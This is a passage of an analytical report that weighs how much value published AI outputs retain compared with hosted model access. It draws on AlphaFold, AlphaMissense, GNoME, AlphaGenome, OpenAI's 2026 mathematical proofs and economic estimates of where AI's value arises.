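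Proteins also work in groups, but AlphaFold 2 initially had no built-in way to predict how two proteins fit together. Users soon found that they could join the two chains with a short artificial link, so that the model treated them as one protein, or renumber the amino acids so that it treated the chains as separate. ColabFold made such predictions easy to run, and they helped researchers work out the structure of the human nuclear pore, a huge complex that controls traffic in and out of the cell's nucleus. DeepMind also released a version of the model designed for complexes. If DeepMind had published only the model's predictions, outside researchers could not have discovered that it had an ability DeepMind hadn't offered.

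The official database took much longer to include complexes. EMBL and DeepMind added them in March 2026, after researchers asked for them. According to Instruct-ERIC, a European network of structural biology facilities, AlphaFold had computed 30 million complexes, and the database added the 1.7 million high-confidence predictions of a protein paired with a copy of itself. Another 18 million less certain predictions were to go into a bulk download. There are more possible pairs of different proteins, since the roughly 20,500 human proteins alone form about 210 million pairs, nearly as many as all the single-protein structures in the database.

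If AlphaFold 2 had been kept closed, outsiders could still have done much of the same work with RoseTTAFold, though less accurately. RoseTTAFold is a public academic program that independently reproduced many of AlphaFold 2's ideas. On the proteins from a 2020 prediction contest, Mirdita and colleagues measured an average score of 0.754 for RoseTTAFold and 0.888 for AlphaFold 2, where 1 is a perfect match.

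### How quickly the entries went out of date

Published predictions of protein structures can go out of date as the catalogue of proteins changes. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) compared the database's 20,504 human entries, computed from the sequences on record in April 2021, with the records of June 2025 and found conflicts in 631, or 3%.

The database as a whole had drifted further. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* compare the version in use until 2025 with its replacement:

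| Entries | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the old version | 214,683,829 | |
| Removed | 39,324,993 | 18% of the old version |
| Changed | 276,539 | 0.1% of the old version |
| Added | 65,711,653 | 27% of the new version |
| In the new version | 241,070,489 | |

Hardly any of the entries that stayed had changed, so the published predictions lasted well. But more than a quarter of the proteins in the new version had no entry in the old one, and anyone who wanted their shapes before the update had to run the model. Bertoni and colleagues acknowledge that the database had fallen several years behind. A developer that kept its model closed would have to repeat the whole computation regularly, or readers would find fewer and fewer of the newest proteins.

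### AlphaMissense's complete table

AlphaMissense estimates whether changing one amino acid in a human protein is likely to cause disease. In September 2023, DeepMind published its predictions for about 71 million such changes but withheld the weights. This is a rare case in which a developer could answer nearly every question of a certain kind in advance.

A published table of predictions also works for questions about private facts. Suppose a genetic test shows that a patient has an unusual amino acid at one position in a heart protein. The doctor can look up that change in the table without any record leaving the hospital. A hosted model would return the same number, but the doctor would have to send the query to the developer. For these questions the retained share is close to 100%.

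Researchers have also built on the AlphaMissense table. *Predictomes, a classifier-curated database of AlphaFold-modeled protein-protein interactions* lists the table's values for all human proteins among its data, and the AlphaFold Database displays them beside its protein structures. Total use is hard to measure because anyone can copy the table and pass it on.

Readers lose more when a question goes beyond a single change. The table has no entries for engineered proteins or for two changes in the same protein, though readers can combine the scores for two changes if their effects add up. Outsiders also can't retrain the model on new clinical evidence. They can compare its scores with patients' records and correct for errors they find, but a better model has to come from DeepMind or from someone who builds a rival.

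### GNoME's crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME model had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. The company offered outsiders the roughly 380,000 it expected to be most stable, but not the model. Google DeepMind (2023) said it would contribute these structures to the Materials Project, a public database run from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

GNoME learned to predict whether a crystal would be stable from thousands of earlier calculations with density functional theory, an approximation to quantum mechanics. It then screened a huge number of candidate crystals. The team recalculated the most promising ones with density functional theory and trained GNoME on the results, over several rounds. According to a 2025 feature in Nature, outsiders had not done this because most academic laboratories can afford such calculations for a handful of compounds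 but not for millions. The theory was already public, and DeepMind published results that others couldn't afford to compute.

DeepMind reported that outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, or 0.2% of the list. This is evidence that GNoME can identify real crystals, but not that publishing the list helped anyone, because those laboratories were working at the same time as DeepMind and had not used it. Two years later, a DeepMind spokesperson gave Nature a similar figure, "more than 700", and said GNoME's structures had helped guide chemists to several new caesium compounds that might be useful in electronics or energy storage. The caesium compounds are better evidence that publication helped, though the benefit is small.

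Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a random sample of the list. According to 404 Media, they found no compound that was credible, useful and novel, though they expected the full list to contain some strikingly new ones. According to Nature, they also objected that more than 18,000 of the compounds contain very scarce radioactive elements, such as promethium, and are unlikely ever to be useful.

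Density functional theory usually predicts a perfectly ordered crystal, which may be stable only near absolute zero. In real materials, similar elements often swap places at random. Johannes Margraf, a chemist at the University of Bayreuth, and his colleagues trained a model on crystals measured in the laboratory, and it predicted that 80% to 84% of GNoME's stable compounds would be disordered. If so, only about 61,000 to 76,000 would exist in the form GNoME predicted, and the others might have different properties.

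Silicon Republic reported that DeepMind stood by all its claims. But Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author of the GNoME paper who has since left DeepMind to found a materials company, acknowledged to Nature that many of the predicted structures will probably turn out to be disordered. He described the list as a signpost to compounds worth investigating.

Access to GNoME itself would not have solved these problems. A chemist who queried a hosted version would have received the same perfectly ordered structure, because the model had learned from the same approximation. Published predictions may therefore deliver a high share of the value of access to the model even when the predictions are poor.

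Testing the predictions is the greater obstacle. If 1,000 laboratories each made one predicted crystal a month, they would need about 32 years to get through the list. Even making a sample may not settle whether a prediction was right. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 compounds from a different set of predictions. Robert Palgrave of University College London and colleagues concluded that none of the materials were new, and that some were known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, replied that chemists normally count making a disordered version as a success.

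A hosted model would help more if it could produce designs on request. Microsoft's MatterGen, for example, proposes crystals with properties a user specifies. Readers of GNoME's list can only filter the crystals already on it. The list includes 528 candidate lithium conductors for batteries, but a battery researcher who needs something else can't request a new batch.

### AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome

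AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, drug-like molecules and one another. Users choose the combination, so a published list of predictions could cover only a small part of what they might ask. In May 2024 DeepMind published a description of the model in Nature and opened AlphaFold Server, but did not release the code. At first, each user could run only ten jobs a day, and the server didn't accept arbitrary drug molecules. Many scientists objected in an open letter to the journal because they couldn't properly check the results or build on them without the code.

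Later that year, DeepMind released the code for running the model, and weights for academic research. Independent groups have since built their own versions and extensions, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026). John Moult, who founded the prediction contest that AlphaFold 2 won, doubts that the team's breakup will do much harm, "because other people are now doing it, too". Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold Server* page still offers free predictions for non-commercial research.

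Companies have fewer options. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that developed AlphaFold 3 with DeepMind, has since built what Hassabis and colleagues call a "unified drug design engine" for its own work. They give no performance figures. The engine resembles the closed model in a theories-only release, except that it is kept secret for commercial reasons rather than for safety. Outsiders have seen neither the engine nor its answers, so they cannot measure what they are missing.

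AlphaGenome reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts, among other things, how active the genes in that stretch will be. DeepMind launched it in June 2025 as a service that researchers could query from their own programs (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025, *AlphaGenome*). In January 2026 DeepMind published the research in Nature and released the model. Anyone who accepts the non-commercial terms on Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models, gets access immediately. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* forbid sharing the model with commercial organisations.

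Particle's news summary *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGenome, an AI That Predicts Gene Regulation* cites DeepMind's figures of about 3,000 researchers making one million queries a day. That is over 300 queries a day per researcher, so many users must be running automated screens. As with AlphaFold Server, a fairly small group accounts for a lot of use.

DeepMind could have published part of this as a table. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which can change to three others, so a table of every single-letter change would have about 9 billion entries. That is 127 times as many as AlphaMissense's table, but still feasible. At today's rate of a million queries a day, with one change per query, users would take 25 years to look up every entry. Precomputing the table would therefore spend most of the computation on changes that nobody would look up for decades. The table would also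 leave out longer insertions and deletions, combinations of changes, and DNA that biologists design themselves.

Both services opened up to academics in under eight months, so neither shows what years of hosted access would do. Even a service that answers tailored queries can disappoint researchers. The scientists who protested about AlphaFold 3 already had hosted access, but they wanted to inspect and modify the model.

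### When a published table was enough

The published predictions worked best where the developer could list every question in advance. A biologist who wants the shape of a catalogued human protein, or a doctor assessing a single amino acid change, loses very little if the model stays closed. People needed the model itself to study combinations, such as two proteins, a protein and a drug, or several changes in one gene.

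Readers also need to know which predictions to trust. Every predicted structure in AlphaFold's database comes with a confidence score for each amino acid, and Hill and Stein cite several studies in which these scores closely tracked the true accuracy on proteins outside the training data. A reader can therefore skip a doubtful region without running an experiment. GNoME's list of crystals had no comparable warning about disorder, its most important error. Outsiders had to build another model to estimate how common the error was, and checking any single crystal still takes a laboratory.

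Publishing predictions takes less work when they stay accurate, but the developer still has to keep the list up to date. AlphaFold's predictions for known proteins barely needed revision in four years, but the database still fell behind because researchers kept finding new proteins. A table of the best treatment for each disease would be harder to keep current, since new trials would change existing answers as well as raise new questions.

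### Results and theories

All five models produce results, whereas a Scientist AI would publish theories. Looking up an answer is much easier than deriving it, so for questions on the list, these cases make a theories-only release look better than it would be. Proteins are an extreme example. Scientists have long known that the forces between amino acids determine how a protein folds, but a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that trying them at 10¹³ a second would take longer than the age of the universe. Knowing the forces gave biologists almost none of the benefit they later got from a database of shapes.

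For questions that the published predictions don't cover, these cases understate what publishing theories could deliver. A good theory of when elements swap places would apply to crystals that nobody has thought of yet, unlike a table of 380,000 crystals. Chemists could also have used it to decide which of GNoME's predictions to ignore. A theory of what makes two proteins stick together could help a biologist narrow down 210 million pairs before running any experiment, which a list of single protein shapes can't do.

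The choice of cases also adds bias, because DeepMind published tables for the problems that suited them and built a service when users had to supply the question. The success of AlphaMissense's table therefore doesn't suggest that most of science would fit into a table. DeepMind also didn't withhold any of these models on the grounds that they were too dangerous for outsiders to query at all, and it published papers on how they worked. Rival groups had the method and the freedom to build substitutes, but users of a Scientist AI's published theories might have neither.

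## Mathematical proofs published from an unreleased OpenAI model

Between May and October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical proofs from AI models that outsiders could not use at the time. This is the closest case to a theories-only release. The models were general-purpose language models rather than Scientist AIs, and a proof is a result that settles one question. But unlike GNoME's list of crystals, a proof also shows a method that mathematicians can try on their own problems.

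### The releases from May to October

| Date in 2026 | Claim | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | The unit-distance conjecture is false | The proof, and a paper by nine mathematicians who had checked it |
| 1 August | Ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science | A 249-page manuscript, Lean proofs and the model's narration of its thinking |
| 8 September | Fluids that obey the Navier–Stokes equations can break down | A 166-page paper and a Lean proof |
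| 6 October | Solutions to hundreds of open problems, or progress on them | 722 manuscripts, with Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |
| 26 October | The local smoothing conjecture is true and the exponential time hypothesis is false | Manuscripts and Lean proofs |
| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory exists in the mathematical sense | Nothing at first, then a Lean proof in November |

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

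The goal of the unit-distance problem is to arrange a given number of points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do much better than a suitable square grid. OpenAI's model found better arrangements using tools from algebraic number theory that most geometers had never tried on the problem.

The August results came from an internal version of Astra, a model that OpenAI began offering to users in September. They include a tighter limit on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems Astra had failed to solve.

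The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The proof came from a newer model, which OpenAI had been training only since 28 August. About 10,000 copies worked together and found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started.

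The October release came from the same model and took far less compute per result. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, a single copy of the model produced nearly all the results, each from a single prompt. OpenAI grouped the 722 manuscripts into 372 families, each with a main result and any companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, citing OpenAI's repository, reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one of them, the model succeeded on about 9%. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

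### Checking the proofs without the model

Readers can check whether a Lean proof is valid by downloading the file and running the checker themselves, without trusting OpenAI or using its model. Quartz (2026) reported that the ten August proofs contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

In October, however, readers had only the written argument for more than half of the main results. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks that some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that within two days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts in which experts had found a significant error. OpenAI also corrected others whose flaws invalidated their conclusions.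 The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but the final number will probably be higher, because experts can't read hundreds of research papers in two days.

Even a valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean and paper versions of the Navier–Stokes proof do not correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI said that its models might have produced two distinct proofs. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI e Navier Stokes in 88 ore* reports that the mathematician Camillo De Lellis considers such discrepancies normal in his field and thinks the overall strategy is fairly robust. The mismatch therefore does little to weaken the theorem, but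 it matters more to someone who reads the paper to learn the method, because the computer has checked a different argument.

Missing citations are another problem for readers. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that, according to experts who studied the August results, two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016. OpenAI originally claimed that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and later changed the wording.

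A missing citation is unfair to the earlier researchers and makes a proof harder to learn from. Another of the ten results settled a long-standing question in group theory, and mathematicians traced its key step to two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, then posted a summary and called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". A Scientist AI's theories would also be harder to learn from if the system did not record which existing ideas it had built on.

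### How far readers got

The unit-distance disproof came with the most human explanation and has the clearest record of follow-on work. Nine mathematicians examined it before its release, and by August OpenAI had listed five papers that built on it. One, by Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov, disproves another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. None of these researchers needed to query OpenAI's unreleased model to benefit from its proof, although some may have used public models.

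De Lellis organised a seminar on the Navier–Stokes proof with four young researchers. They now understand the general strategy well but have not yet mastered many of the details. Specialists can evidently learn from a long AI-written proof, but it takes weeks of work.

The October manuscripts were much harder to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive, and found that the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better than before. OpenAI described the collection as raw research data. The unit-distance proof had nine careful readers, and giving each of the 372 families the same attention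 would take 3,348 reading assignments. Other mathematicians have limited time, and a developer that published many theories at once would face the same limit.

Public models can take on some of this work. Astra formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes result in Lean in 17 hours, whereas 10,000 copies of a more capable model took 88 hours to find the proof. This is the best evidence so far that a weaker model can use what a stronger one discovers, but it is not conclusive. OpenAI ran Astra itself and may have used far more computing power than an outside user could afford. And if Hansen is right that the Lean code contains a different argument from the paper's, Astra may not have explained the paper.

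*‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* in The Indian Express quotes the Association for Human Mathematics, a professional group with about 750 members, which rejected OpenAI's claim that the October release advanced the subject. The association wants a science centred on human understanding, and by that standard a proof that nobody can follow has little value. An engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true could find the same proof almost as useful as a clear one. The share of value that publication retains therefore depends on what readers want from a theory as well as on how well they can use it.

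### The late-October results

On 26 October OpenAI tried a different way of releasing each of three results. For local smoothing, a conjecture about how waves spread out, it published the proof directly, as it had done earlier in the month. For the exponential time hypothesis, it published the model's output and asked outside experts to explain it. For Yang–Mills theory, it left the decision about publication to a group of physicists. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI will seek no academic credit for the discoveries and that the experts will get credit for their explanations.

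The exponential time hypothesis concerns the task of finding out whether any combination of true and false values for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but the hypothesis states that in the worst case the time still grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026), the model found a disproof on 16 October and OpenAI had a Lean version a day later. Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are reviewing the result with Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

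OpenAI also published an algorithm that counts the solutions of such formulas faster than the hypothesis allows. This kind of counting is closely related to adding up all the combinations of unobserved causes in the wet-grass example. If the algorithm leads to practical software, readers with modest computers could get more answers out of any published theory. That is far from certain, because a method can be faster in principle and still too slow for any problem of realistic size.

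The disproof would also affect one of the five papers that followed from the unit-distance result. Saha, Xu and Ye showed that a certain geometric task needs a lot of computing time, assuming a stronger version of the hypothesis. If the weaker version is false, the stronger one is too, so their conclusion would lose its support. Other publications from the same developer can make a published theory out of date, and readers who cannot query the model have to notice the conflict without its help.

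Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium Prize problem asks for proofs that the theory is mathematically sound and that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the proof of soundness. Its models had produced that proof on 9 September, but the company waited for a Lean version, which it finished on 16 October. It then gave the 1,147-page written proof to five physicists led by David Gross.

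The announcement was hard to assess without the proof. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics department website, complained that the press release did not make clear exactly what OpenAI had proved. Outsiders could learn almost nothing from the claim except that a proof might exist. Such news can still be valuable, since OpenAI had begun its own attempt on the Millennium problems after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of them.

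On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, which the Lean checker cannot do. They published the Lean code, about a million lines, but withheld the written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". Mathematicians could then confirm that the theorem was true but had no readable explanation of why.

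The Lean code guarantees that one answer is correct but explains very little to a person, which is roughly the reverse of what a Scientist AI is supposed to publish. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem statement, calls the proof a very important milestone but expects it to change little in how physicists work, because Yang–Mills theory already makes extremely accurate predictions.

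### The advisory group

Mathematicians objected both to OpenAI's results and to how it published them. On 11 September more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter against AI companies using famous open problems to measure their models. Ten days later OpenAI announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, made up of nine mathematicians including De Lellis, Witten, Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer. According to Infobae's *OpenAI se apoya en un grupo de matemáticos de élite* (2026), OpenAI does not pay them and they can publish their advice, but they do not advise on the pace of the company's internal research. Hairer warned that AI companies would try to use whatever the group said for public relations.

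According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the group recommended in late September that companies release results promptly, use established academic channels where possible, and disclose the model's name, the prompts and the computing cost. It also asked them not to use mathematical results as marketing. A week later, OpenAI published its estimates of computing cost, the number of problems attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families. It withheld the prompts and the model's name. Sutherland also wanted a list of the thousands of problems that the model had failed to solve, which would show outsiders the limits of the closed model's abilities.

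But better publication would not address the group's main objection. The group asked companies to stop testing their internal models on advanced open problems altogether, and warned of a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else in mathematics. It later called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills details.

### What access added

No released model has yet given outsiders the abilities behind the October manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published with the manuscripts, says the company is working to release the model responsibly but gives no date. After 10 November, Mint still described the Yang–Mills proof as coming from an unreleased model, and an Infobae article dated 29 November described the model behind the manuscripts as not yet public. Astra reached users about a month after OpenAI published its ten proofs, which left little time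 to see what readers would do with the proofs alone.

The closest comparison is a project by two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of NYU and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, who used Anthropic's models and OpenAI's coding tool Codex throughout. On 7 September they announced that a smooth flow under the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can also break down when an external force acts on it. On 20 November they announced a stronger solution of the Navier–Stokes problem than the one OpenAI had published, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

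The same day, Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians confirmed a day later that it passed several checkers.

Buckmaster and Alpöge chose the question and could keep putting new drafts to the models until they had a result. Readers of the October manuscripts got answers to problems that OpenAI or the model had selected. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which they found very specific or contrary to expert opinion, and suggested that the model had posed them. OpenAI's staff also gained from working with the model directly. After it produced a result on the Euler equations, they moved more copies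 to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas from one group of copies to another.

This comparison probably exaggerates what ordinary users would gain from access. Alpöge works for a company that builds such models and may have used versions that the public cannot. He and Buckmaster may also have learned from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which had been public for ten weeks when they announced their stronger one. A mathematician might also sometimes succeed without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without it, and other mathematicians are still checking the draft.

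The October figures give a rough estimate of how much computing time a tailored query would need. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. If each failed attempt took as long, the 4,000 problems used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family published. Individual mathematicians could afford that for a problem they cared about. Publication helps them with that problem only if OpenAI included it or a published method applies.

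If OpenAI releases the model, researchers could measure what access adds much as Murray and colleagues did with the Cre-lox mice. They would compare how quickly mathematicians solve the problems the October papers left open with how quickly they solve similar problems on which the new model is no better than the old ones.

### The risk to users' unpublished work

Mathematicians can read a published proof without revealing anything to its developer, but if they put a half-finished argument into a hosted model, they show it to a company that may be working on the same problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. When Buckmaster learned of OpenAI's proof, he asked the company whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. Smithsonian magazine reports that the company told him the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked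 again about training. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the drafts and that he was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or its model saw the pair's work before it was public. It acknowledges that the pair were first on the forced Euler problem, but says that its own proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result covers a different case, in which no external force acts. It also wrote that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Outsiders can't check, because they can't see the model's training data.

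The law gives these users little protection. *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026) notes that the platform usually writes its own terms of service and may allow itself to keep what users enter. Trade secret law may not apply if a court decides that a researcher gave up secrecy by submitting the work, and copyright does not protect ideas or methods. American regulators could still act against a company that misled users about privacy.

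This risk makes hosted access worth less than the answers it provides, so publishing only the theories retains a larger share of the model's value. A mathematician who would never put her best idea into a company's model gains less from access than one who would. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute as being about whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools for unpublished discoveries.

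Keeping the model closed does not remove the threat of competition, though. Some mathematicians now rush out drafts to claim credit for ideas before an AI finds them, and others hide what they are working on. A developer with a closed Scientist AI could also overtake anyone who had published promising early work, and outsiders would have no equally capable tool.

### Why mathematics favours publication

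A theorem holds for every reader, so OpenAI could answer the question about the Navier–Stokes equations completely without knowing who would read the answer. Mathematicians also maintain public lists of open problems, which give a developer thousands of well-defined questions to start from.

Outsiders can also check a proof without a laboratory, which they need for GNoME's crystals and would need for a theory of disease. Readers of a theory of disease would have to rely much more on the developer's probabilities, and might want to ask the model why it assigned them.

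Mathematicians are also unusually well prepared to use theories published without the model, because their training consists largely of reading proofs and working out what else follows. Even so, many of them could not follow what OpenAI had published. A nurse or a farmer would find it much harder to get a usable answer from a set of new theories.

The case may be too pessimistic in another respect. OpenAI's models searched for proofs that would pass a check, and some of those proofs are enormous. The Scientist AI design rewards short theories that are easy to reason from, so its output might be closer to Thom's summary than to a million lines of Lean. But some true theorems may have no short proof.

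## Usage data and economic estimates of where AI's value arises

Mathematical proofs are a small part of what people might want from a Scientist AI. Publishing its theories could retain most of its value if that value lies in discoveries anyone can use once they exist, but would retain much less if it lies in help with each person's daily work. Economists and AI developers disagree about which matters more for AI in general.

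### Discoveries that spread once made

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that discoveries could be an important source of AI's value. He estimates that major discoveries, made about once a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are general techniques for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He guesses that powerful AI could increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold, compressing the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He expects the benefits to spread because medicines generally reach patients once they are developed.

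The economist Paul Romer explained in 1990 that one discovery can be worth so much because every factory can use the same design at once, whereas a machine can serve only one factory at a time. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had captured about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. At that rate, a company that makes an extra $1 billion from an innovation has created about $50 billion of value.

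These arguments support a theories-only release less than they seem to. Nordhaus studied innovations that people could buy, so his estimate measures how widely the benefits spread after someone has turned an idea into a product, not how many more products researchers would develop if they could query a better model. Amodei's own example, CRISPR, also shows how long a published observation can go unused. Biologists first noticed the sequences in bacterial DNA in the 1980s but took about another 25 years to turn the system into a gene-editing tool. A Scientist AI might have published that application along with a theory of what the sequences do. If it had not, a biologist with hosted access could have asked for a way to cut DNA at a chosen point.

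Amodei expects most of the gain to come from a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs people or robots to run them, and invents new methods, rather than from AI that only analyses data. If a Scientist AI stayed closed, only the developer's staff and partners would get its advice on experiments, and the developer would decide which diseases to work on.

### Ordinary work done widely

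Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, disputes the view of Amodei and other heads of AI companies that most of AI's value will come from research and development (R&D). Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. In official statistics, private R&D accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public research, which has a smaller budget but probably larger benefits for others. Research therefore accounts for about a fifth of the growth. About half came from more and better equipment per worker, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

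Erdil and Barnett also estimate that 1% more labour in the American economy raises output by about 0.6%, while 1% more research raises it by about 0.12%, a fifth as much. They conclude that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy, although they agree that a technology used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

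Their figures describe the value of automating a whole category of work. For a Scientist AI that can answer only a limited number of questions a day, the relevant question is where a little more help is worth most. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so 1% more labour costs 20 times as much as 1% more research labour. For the same money, research labour would add 0.12% to output, four times the 0.03% from general labour. The true advantage is smaller, because research also needs equipment and takes years to raise output.

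One objection to Erdil and Barnett is that the statistics understate the value of research because much of its benefit goes to people other than the innovator, as Nordhaus found. They reply that even if research caused all the growth not explained by labour and equipment, published estimates imply that 1% more research raises output by about 0.3%, only half the effect of 1% more labour. Their measure also leaves out much of what Amodei hopes for. A drug that gave retired people five more healthy years would add little to output per hour, however much they valued those years.

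Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that six needed only abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. They therefore expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can take over research. OpenAI's proofs are partial evidence against that order, because its models solved open research problems while people still did most ordinary jobs. But proving theorems needs almost no physical work, so Erdil and Barnett could still be right about medicine.

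Later estimates of the value of ordinary work vary widely. In September 2026 Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three other economists published scenarios for Anthropic's research institute, based on how many tasks AI does and how fully it automates them. They do not offer these scenarios as forecasts. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026), American output in 2030 would be 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% higher than without AI.

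### What broad deployment means for a Scientist AI

A Scientist AI would not do ordinary jobs, because it is not an agent. If Erdil and Barnett are right, most of AI's value will come from other systems, and outsiders can use those systems whether or not the Scientist AI is closed. The retained share includes only the value that hosted access to the Scientist AI would add.

A Scientist AI could add a lot of value as a guardrail, which needs live queries because it has to judge actions that nobody could list in advance. Suppose AI agents do work worth 100 units a year, and a hosted guardrail makes 10% more of that work safe enough to allow, adding 10 units. Suppose hosted access also adds 20 units through research, and publication retains half of the research value and none of the guardrail value. Publication then delivers 10 of the 30 units, or 33%. If the agents' work is worth 400 units,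 the guardrail adds 40 and publication delivers 10 of 60 units, or 17%. Outsiders therefore lose more without the guardrail when more of the value comes from agents doing ordinary work.

### What people ask general assistants

People mostly use general assistants for things that have little to do with discovery. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, more than 70% of them unrelated to work. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations.

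In the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) classified what each conversation produced. Explanations were the most common output at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. A published theory could most easily replace explanations, because documents and guidance usually depend on the user's own material or circumstances.

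Research is a small part of AI use. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (July 2026) reports that about 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, sending 8.4 million messages. That is about 0.05% of the total number of messages sent weekly a year earlier. Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025 put scientific tasks at 7.2% of Claude use, but it defined them more broadly and covered a different group of users. Neither figure measures value, since one message that leads to a new drug could be worth more than a vast number of routine ones.

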